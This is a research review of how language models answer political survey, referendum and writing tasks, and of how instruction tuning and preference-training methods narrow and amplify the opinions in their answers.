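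The study's design only partly supports this reading. Smartvote's questions are not all abstract, and one is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments on both sides, while the main referendum prompts did not. When Barmettler supplied longer versions of the booklet, including the full text with its arguments, the models gave the same answer across all versions in 81% to 96% of cases, so exposure to counterarguments can't be the main cause. A summary of a specific bill could still affect answers in a way that a one-line proposal doesn't, but Barmettler did not test the same policy in both forms, so differences between the issues could also explain the shift.

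A simple tendency to say "no" explains the answers of two models. Grok voted "yes" on 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where "yes" was the progressive answer and 94% of those where "yes" was the conservative one. The other six models had no such tendency.

| Model | "Yes" votes, German prompts | Same vote in all four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% |
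| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50.0% |

The last column is a rough test of wording, because the government publishes its booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The language hardly mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Mistral voted "yes" on 17% of the German versions and 82% of the Romansh ones, although it refused 42% of the Romansh requests. For Mistral and Llama, a result from a single language is therefore weak evidence of a stable political position. Barmettler did not vary the wording within a language.

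A more serious problem may be that the models remembered the referendum results. Their training data probably included news coverage of most of these referendums, and each prompt gave the title and date. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 97.9% of cases, which Barmettler accepts could largely reflect remembered results. Memory could also explain the shift towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that even perfect memory would not. A model that always voted with the majority would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had won, and parties in the middle usually win more often than those at either end.

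Barmettler tested whether the models were remembering results by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched the majority in 80% of earlier votes and 75% of later ones, and Llama in 75% and 62.5%. But there were only eight later votes for each model, and both matched the majority much less often than GPT-5.4, which did so almost every time. Llama and Mistral answered inconsistently across languages, which makes memory a less likely explanation for their answers, while GPT-5.4 answered consistently, as a model would if it remembered the results. Asking models about referendums before they take place would be a much better test of whether the shift is real.

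### Role-play and writing tasks

Two other studies from 2026 replaced the questionnaire with longer tasks. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on topics such as a minimum wage, neighbourhood surveillance and a carbon tax. Each scenario has four stages, in which the model reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, states what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and reflects on what it sacrificed. Three language-model judges, two of which were also tested, score each reply on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The weighted total runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

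Seven of the models scored left of centre, with averages between about 25 and 39. The paper gives three different figures for Grok 4.1: −22.7 in the text, an average of −7.81 in the main results table, and −17.84 in a table of individual traits. The −7.81 average was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27) because Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios. All three figures put Grok to the right of the other models, but they don't establish how far right of centre it is. The two tables also differ on which model is furthest left, with Llama at 38.64 in one and Claude at 27.59 in the other.

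The scale's zero point is also doubtful, because a deliberately balanced reply that Khetan and Khetan gave the judges scored +15.5 on average. The choice of traits probably explains much of this, since "nuanced pragmatism" counts as left and "moral certainty" as right. A reply with the highest score for nuance, the lowest for certainty and a middle score on every other trait would get +18.75. Some of the apparent left lean may therefore be ordinary hedging.

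The differences between topics are easier to interpret. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. GPT favoured a $25 minimum wage, while Grok and Claude opposed it. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied writing assistance, a more common use of chatbots. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, they asked six models to write essays, speeches, letters and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. Each proposal appeared in 77 writing tasks, with neutral, positive and negative framing. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text's stance on the proposal.

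With neutral framing, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, although the list included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. This looks more like a tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes than a political programme. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a "neutral" request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour.

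The five models other than Grok supported, on average, two gender recognition proposals that point in opposite political directions. On a scale from −2 to +2, their mean scores were +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Grok's scores of −0.46 and +1.92 were consistently conservative. It also gave more support than the others to deporting people with dual citizenship, imprisoning children and banning burqas in public.

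The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distances are also weak evidence of ideology. Parties can only score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, so a model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and the actual distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall within that range. Bruinsma and colleagues have not finished checking the automatic classifications against human ones.

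### Which people give the most similar answers?

A model's place on a left–right scale doesn't show which people share its answers. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find this out by country. It introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys, and found that an Anthropic model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. That model is long obsolete, and national averages hide differences within a country.

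Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked at both levels. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. Each model answered 47 questions on values and opinions, all in English, 20 times each. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer to a question and measured its distance from each respondent's answer, which gave a score from 0 to 1.

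Agreement was highest with respondents in Sweden and lowest with those in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.090. The models' answers also agreed more with those of people who were better educated, wealthier or less religious. The gap in agreement was 0.039 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income, and 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims. Agreement was 0.0095 higher with women than with men.

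Wightman and colleagues reweighted the national samples to have similar mixes of age, education, income and other traits, and the differences between countries barely shrank. Country alone also predicted agreement with the models at least as well as all 15 personal characteristics together. But country mattered much less for most models on 21 questions about general personal values. How "Western" a model appears therefore depends partly on whether the questions are about current political issues or about values such as creativity and loyalty.

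The overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, need more cautious interpretation than the differences between groups. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest scores, and both often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so it can score well without matching many people exactly.

Refusals varied even more. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer in 20.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19.5%, compared with 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Mistral Large. For eight questions, at least one model refused every time, and Wightman and colleagues left these out of the main comparison. Most concerned controversial subjects or particular institutions. One asked respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People also skipped these two questions more than any others,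 at rates of 14.9% and 13.2%. The main comparison therefore covers the less contentious part of the survey.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and links this aim to the Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In March 2026, OpenAI also released a general set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

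OpenAI's test of political bias examines written replies. According to MediaPost, the company found three main forms of bias: presenting a political view as the model's own, covering one side more fully where several deserve attention, and using language that amplifies the user's slant. Political refusals were rare. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports the company's claim of a 30% reduction with GPT-5, which OpenAI measured itself using its own definition of bias. The article also reports that OpenAI still considers political bias in language models an open research problem.

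Anthropic tests whether a model treats the two sides of an issue alike by grading pairs of replies for even-handedness. The appendix to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the usual grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed although one reply, while helpful and neutral in tone, did not engage with the request. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the grader counts evasion as neutrality.

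### How one model can give balanced replies and one-sided votes

A model can do well on these tests and still score left of centre on Smartvote. Developers evaluate replies in which the model can describe several positions, attribute them to other people and decline to choose. Barmettler's prompts required a single answer without elaboration, so the models could not respond in the way that developers reward.

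The way researchers record the answer can then exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model gives the left-wing option a probability of 55% on each of 50 yes/no questions. At temperature 0, which Barmettler used, it would choose that option all 50 times. Counting those answers would make the model look uniformly left-wing, even though its probabilities show only a slight lean. The 55% might itself come from the order of the options or some other effect of the format.

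PoliticsBench provides some evidence that models take firmer positions when the task presses them to decide. Commitment scores averaged 3.08 out of 5 for direct questions and 4.47 across the role-play stages, which apply that pressure. The models' political scores moved little to the left or right. On the 200-point scale, they rose by an average of 0.61 points between the first stage and the last, and each model's largest difference between any two stages averaged 3.63 points.

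Refusal rates depend on the task in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the Swiss votes when given only the German summary, but 13% when given the full booklet. An older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused only 0.6% of the Swedish writing requests. Barmettler also counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so a balanced discussion of a referendum would have counted the same as "I can't answer that".

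Training shapes both the forced vote and the balanced reply, so the forced vote should not be treated as a real opinion that the balanced reply hides. Each is informative about its own setting. The forced vote matters when someone uses a model to choose between options, for instance to rank proposals automatically. The content and emphasis of the longer reply matter more for a person reading about an election.

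Users also perceive bias in longer replies. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave answers that users found more neutral and trusted more. Users' perceptions can be wrong, but this result makes it less likely that the lean is just a by-product of multiple-choice questions.

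### Is a lean a fault?

The main argument for treating it as one is that chatbots might influence their users' opinions. Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants changed users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing. Barmettler adds that 8 of the 48 Swiss referendums were decided by less than 3 percentage points, so even a small effect on voters could matter. Because the models' questionnaire answers are so similar, someone who consults a second chatbot may get the same lean and mistake it for independent confirmation.

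This does not mean that a model should reproduce the population's answers, partly because someone would have to decide which population. The same answers can be moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in a similar writing test for the United States, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Wightman and colleagues point out that matching a national majority would also leave out minority views.

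Some survey questions also have better and worse answers. The European Social Survey asks whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. A model that copied the distribution of public answers would sometimes say the causes are entirely natural, which would misinform users. On questions about equal rights, closer agreement with some groups would mean expressing more prejudice, a concern Santurkar and colleagues had already raised about their own scores.

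Neutrality is a different aim from matching the population. Fisher and others, cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, argue that political neutrality has several incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgement is not feasible and may not be desirable. For example, giving both sides equal space can conflict with giving each claim the weight its evidence deserves.

A consistent lean towards one side is hardest to justify on questions of values that evidence can't settle, such as how high a wealth tax should be or whether the law should recognise a third gender, because people of all parties use these models. On factual questions, a model that differs from public opinion may simply be right. User ratings of neutrality, like those in the Stanford research, can't separate the two cases, because a reply may also gain trust by leaving out a fact that readers would rather not hear.

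## How do a model's answers change once it has been instruction-tuned?

The left-of-centre lean of current models could come from the text used to train base models, from post-training, or from both. Researchers can investigate this by putting the same questions to a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Tuning can change which way the answers lean and how concentrated they are, meaning how much of the probability goes to a single option. The evidence that tuning concentrates answers is newer and more consistent than the evidence about the direction of the lean.

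### OpenAI's models in 2023

The table gives some of Santurkar and colleagues' alignment scores between groups of Americans and the default answers of two models, the GPT-3 base model davinci and the later, tuned text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
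| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Every similarity score fell, so text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci had been. But similarity fell less for liberals than for conservatives, and the closest ideological group changed from moderates to liberals. The closest income group changed from the poorest to the richest. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. They could not test the connection because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models.

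Tuning changed AI21's j1-grande much less. Its similarity to very conservative respondents fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while its similarity to liberals barely moved, from 0.786 to 0.788. This shift toward liberals relative to very conservative respondents was about half as large as in OpenAI's models, and both versions of j1-grande were closest to moderates. The lean also depended on the topic, and on religion even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

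### The modal test

A simpler explanation than politics for the general fall in OpenAI's scores is that text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability on most questions. People disagree even within a group, so no single answer can match the group's spread of opinion.

Concentrating answers on one option can also make a model's political lean look larger. Suppose that 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer "yes" to a question, and that we compare how two hypothetical models answer it.

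| Model's probability of "yes" | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models favour "yes", but the gap between the groups is five times as large for the model whose answers are concentrated. Some of the widening gap in OpenAI's scores could therefore come from a slight lean that davinci already had.

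To find out whose views the concentrated answers matched, Santurkar and colleagues also concentrated the human answers. They used temperature scaling, which raises each option's share to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. With a power of 10, for instance, a 60/40 split becomes about 98/2. This produces a "modal" version of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer.

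On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 put almost all its weight on the most common answer among liberals and moderates, and little on the answers of liberals and moderates who disagree. No other model showed this pattern. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Comparing only the most common answers would make the model look highly representative of Democrats, but comparing the full distributions shows a poor match.

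These results come from older models, and comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. Some of the difference from davinci may therefore have arisen before instruction tuning began.

### Does tuning move answers in a consistent direction?

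Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured how much more nine open models agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere. The models came from two families, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and included both base models. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows the difference in percentage points. A negative number means the model agreed less with Americans than with people elsewhere.

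| Compared with | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. The other tuned models showed similar trends, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans.

How concentrated a model's answers are may explain part of this too. A base model that spreads its answers almost evenly will look most like whichever population is most divided, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with US surveys. So the base models' closeness to Nigeria may have had little to do with Nigerian views, and agreement scores alone can't rule this out.

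A second experiment by Ryan and colleagues suggests that preference training doesn't always pass a reward model's opinions on to the tuned model. They took the reward model used to train Starling, a tuned version of Mistral, and had it score answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.85 with Americans' ratings in a 2023 Gallup poll, but Starling ranked countries much as the Mistral base model did. They think a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in the training prompts, so the tuned model keeps the base model's preferences there.

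Base models have plenty of political text to learn from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in the pre-training data of open models as in their post-training data.

A literature summary in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that tuned models tend to lean further left than their base models. Most of the studies it draws on concern the United States. They include work by Santurkar and colleagues, so the summary is not independent confirmation.

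*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark of political stances, found another change in more recent models. In all three families tested, the tuned models gave more neutral answers than their base versions, a change that a left-right score can miss.

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

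Developers' efforts to make models politically neutral could explain the increase in neutral answers, which a forced-choice survey would hide. Tuning's effect on the consistency of stances varied by model. Agreement between answers rose from 56.9% to 61.7% for Llama but fell from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma. For Qwen, it fell slightly overall but rose from 63.0% to 70.3% when neutral and unsure answers were excluded.

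### Questions on which people agree or disagree

*SimBench* offers broader evidence on concentration. It tests how well a model predicts the split of human answers in 20 datasets, which range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than giving every option an equal share.

The researchers compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers, again scaled from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). On the questions where people agreed most, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions,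 so the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker.

On a yes/no question, even a 76/24 split has an entropy of about 0.8, and a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97. Many questions that pollsters ask because the public is divided would therefore fall in the range where tuning makes predictions worse.

Across all questions, tuning still helped on average. A mediation analysis, which tries to separate the ways one thing affects another, attributed a gain of 6.46 points to tuning's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points to narrower answer distributions. The analysis assumes that nothing else about the models affects both the spread of their answers and their accuracy, which is hard to guarantee with released models. The effect of tuning also varied with model size, and the OLMo-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters predicted people's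 answers better than their tuned versions did.

*SimBench* uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, so its comparison shows what each type of model can do with a suitable method, not how tuning changes their default answers. Using token probabilities for both would probably have made tuning look worse.

The researchers attribute the pattern to the training objectives. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to text that people write, so the model must give some probability to minority answers. Under RLHF, a model can do well by concentrating on one type of answer and neglecting other acceptable ones.

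Further training does not have to cause this loss. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Both beat the base model, but Centaur did so without the loss on divided questions, because it kept the base model's ability to predict a wide spread of answers.

### A test with no opinion in it

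A tuned model might concentrate its answers to opinion questions because it has learned which answer is better. That explanation doesn't apply when the model is asked for a random number, because no number is better than another and the correct distribution is even. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked for random numbers from 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Ansari calculated the probability of each possible answer directly instead of collecting samples.

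The measure is the total variation distance from an even distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, it can range from 0 to 0.967. It increased in all 15 pairs, five of which appear below.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite number, base | Favourite number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
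| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Only 3 of the 15 tuned models kept their base model's favourite answer, so tuning does not simply amplify what the base model already favoured. The tuned Gemma model answers 17 practically every time, although its base version gave 17 slightly less than an equal share. The clearest counterexample is Qwen3 1.7B, whose base version gave 17 more than five times an equal share but whose tuned version almost never chose it.

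A tuned model's dominant answer to a survey question may therefore not be a stronger version of the base model's preference. The analogy with choosing numbers is loose, though, because most base models only weakly favoured one number, while a political question may give them a much stronger basis for preferring one answer.

Tuning can give different models the same tendencies even when it doesn't lead them to the same answer. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, base models picked 10 and 20 slightly more often than random choice would, whereas the typical tuned model picked them at only 6% of the random rate. Tuned models also almost never picked 1 or 30.

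Ansari tested whether the sampling settings caused the concentration. A common setting that discards unlikely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the distance. Differences between the prompts may account for more. Base models continued a list with two worked examples, while tuned models received a request in chat format with "Answer:" already filled in. Both kinds of model therefore gave the number in the same position, but the surrounding text differed.

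### The stage at which variety disappears

Some developers release intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure how varied a model's answers are after each stage of post-training. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It is e raised to the power of the average entropy over an answer's tokens. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

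Across several tasks, tuned models had branching factors two to five times smaller than those of base models. The difference was sometimes larger at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Survey researchers often read an answer from its first token, which is where tuning can narrow the model's output most.

Part of this narrowing may come from the assistant's style of writing. In another experiment, Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, and a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. The branching factor fell after these insertions, most of which came early in the answer. Yang and colleagues infer that base models can already produce predictable text, and that a few words in an assistant's style can trigger it.

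Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three types of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and its SFT data came from two other models. The Instruct version answers directly and was trained on more varied SFT data. The developers made the RL-Zero versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

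| Source and model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, OLMo-2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% | not tested |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% |

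The OLMo-2 figures measure the branching factor in story writing and the Olmo 3 figures measure variety in meaning, so their sizes aren't comparable. In both sets, no single training stage is always responsible for the loss of variety. SFT removed more variety than DPO from the smaller OLMo-2 model and less from the larger one. DPO removed little from Olmo 3 Think, probably because SFT had left little to remove. Think and Instruct kept similar amounts of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%.

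The RL-Zero versions kept 93% on average but were less capable than Think. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solved 93%. Some of the variety that post-training removes therefore consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83.4% remained on a test of following detailed instructions.

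Questions of value mostly have no correct answer, so mistakes are a poor explanation for why answers to them become less varied. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's. Even so, an automatic test for logical contradiction found that Think's answers to the same prompt still tended to contradict one another, more than Instruct's did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. Their measures also do not show which viewpoints disappear when answers become more alike.

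They also made Think answer without written reasoning, to check whether the reasoning was causing the narrowing. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers, but variety did not recover. The narrowing had become part of the model during training, so a survey researcher can't undo it by turning reasoning off.

### What released models cannot show

Comparing a base model with its released tuned version measures the combined effect of everything the developer did. For example, two of Ryan and colleagues' models, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO, share a base model but were tuned differently. Meta used RLHF, human feedback and private data for Llama 2 Chat, while Tülu 2's developers used DPO, feedback from GPT-4 and different example answers. If the two models gave different survey answers, any of these choices could be the reason.

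Comparing intermediate versions only partly solves the problem, because each stage brings new data as well as a new method. The 62% fall at Think's SFT stage is the effect of copying two particular models, and SFT on answers from many people might have preserved more variety. The developers built the Instruct version from Think after SFT, so it is not a separate test of SFT. The additional training restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

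The prompt format usually changes too. Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's, while base models get plain text. Karouzos and colleagues cite research in which the template itself reduced variety. Giving both models plain text would remove this difference, but few people use a tuned model that way. To isolate the effect of a training method, researchers must train copies of one base model and change one thing at a time. The one-sided training experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) come closer to this.

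## Which fine-tuning methods shift the answers, and by how much?

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, so a short calculation shows how far either method would move a model's answers if training reached it. Training often stops well short of that optimum, and the results then depend on the method, the order of the training stages and the opinions in the data.

### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

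For each question, training looks for the answer distribution with the highest value of

expected reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly training optimises the reward. A larger β means a lighter penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a question allows two views, and the first earns Δ more reward than the second. Let b be the probability of the first view before training and p its probability afterwards. Shifting a little more probability to the first view gains Δ per unit and costs (1/β) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(b/(1 − b))] per unit. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, which gives

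p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × exp(βΔ)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward view over the other by exp(βΔ). Real answers can express each view in many wordings, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* shows that the odds still grow by at least this factor if every answer expressing the favored view receives a reward at least Δ higher than every answer expressing the other.

If two views start at even odds and the favoured one has a reward 0.1 higher, β = 10 multiplies its odds by exp(1), or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 73%. With β = 50, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the probability rises to 99.3%. If the favoured view starts at 10% instead, it reaches 23% with β = 10 and 94% with β = 50.

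A gap of this size can come from a very slight majority among annotators. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If a share s prefers the first answer, the gap is ln(s/(1 − s)). The table shows the results for a model that starts out evenly split between the two answers.

| Annotators who prefer the view | Reward gap Δ | Model's probability, β = 10 | Model's probability, β = 50 |
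|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 88% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A single reward score can't show whether people are divided or all share the same mild preference. In both cases one answer scores slightly higher, and a large β makes the model give that answer almost every time.

The values of β in the table are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically give the penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper calls this weight β, but it is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature, which would be between 10 and 100. If a model starts out equally likely to give each answer, only an inverse temperature of 1 would reproduce the annotators' split.

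Without any penalty, the model collapses onto a single answer, as Rafailov and colleagues warned. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that even a 51/49 split then leads the model to express only the majority view.

Amplifying the majority view can be useful when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. A model that follows the majority would correct those individual mistakes. On questions of values, however, the minority may not be mistaken. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists further amplification of majority views as one possible effect of stronger optimisation.

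SFT instead trains a model to give each training answer a high probability, so in theory it should reproduce the mix of answers in the training data without amplifying the majority. If 60% of the training answers to a question are "yes", the ideal model says "yes" 60% of the time.

### Training on mixed opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the opinions in the training data. They kept the OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

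| Group 1 | Group 2 | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | Republicans and those leaning Republican | 200 |
| College graduates | People with at most a high-school education | 156 |
| Evangelical Protestants | Everyone else | 104 |

A language model reworded half of the questions 25 times each, and these rewordings became the training examples. Liu and colleagues call this half "covered" and the other half, which never appeared in training, "uncovered". They made 11 versions of the training data, in which group 1's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

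In SFT, this mixture set how often each group's answer was the target. In DPO, the two groups' answers formed a pair, and the mixture set how often each was the preferred one. In GRPO, each time a question came up, a random draw weighted by the mixture determined which group's answer would earn the reward, and the model then produced eight answers.

The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Before training, each model chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so their initial answers were not a useful measure of values. Every training sequence began with SFT, which taught the models to respond with an option number. Some sequences ended there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. In the main experiment, all stages except the last used an even mixture.

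To score a model, the researchers took its most probable answer to each question and calculated

agreement = (matches with group 1) / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that matched Democrats on 72 questions, Republicans on 26 and neither on 2 would score 72/98, or 0.73. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. Liu and colleagues call the imbalance "amplified" if the score is on the same side of 0.5 as the training mixture but further from 0.5.

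The table shows average amplification on the covered questions, in percentage points. Each average combines three models, three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average with these mixtures is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Average amplification | Lowest and highest of the nine results |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
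| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

Every sequence of fine-tuning methods amplified the imbalance on average, and 44 of the 45 individual results showed amplification. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. When 60% of the answers in the last training stage were Democratic, Llama's score on party was 0.72 with SFT alone, 0.75 with SFT and DPO, and 0.70 with SFT and GRPO. The sequence ending in DPO and then GRPO needed 80% Democratic answers to reach 0.74.

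The low figures for GRPO are surprising because Liu and colleagues ran it without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so at the optimum it should give the majority's answer every time. They suggest that GRPO runs out of useful signal, because it learns from differences in reward among the eight answers, and these differences shrink when most of the answers are the same. DPO makes models very confident in one option, so a later GRPO stage has little to compare.

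If this explanation is right, the last stage of the sequence with the least amplification moves the model less from its balanced starting point, and the sequence is no more faithful to the training mixture than the others.

On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models leaned towards the group with more answers in that data, so they had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But the lean was smaller than the imbalance in the data (negative amplification) in 43 of the 45 results.

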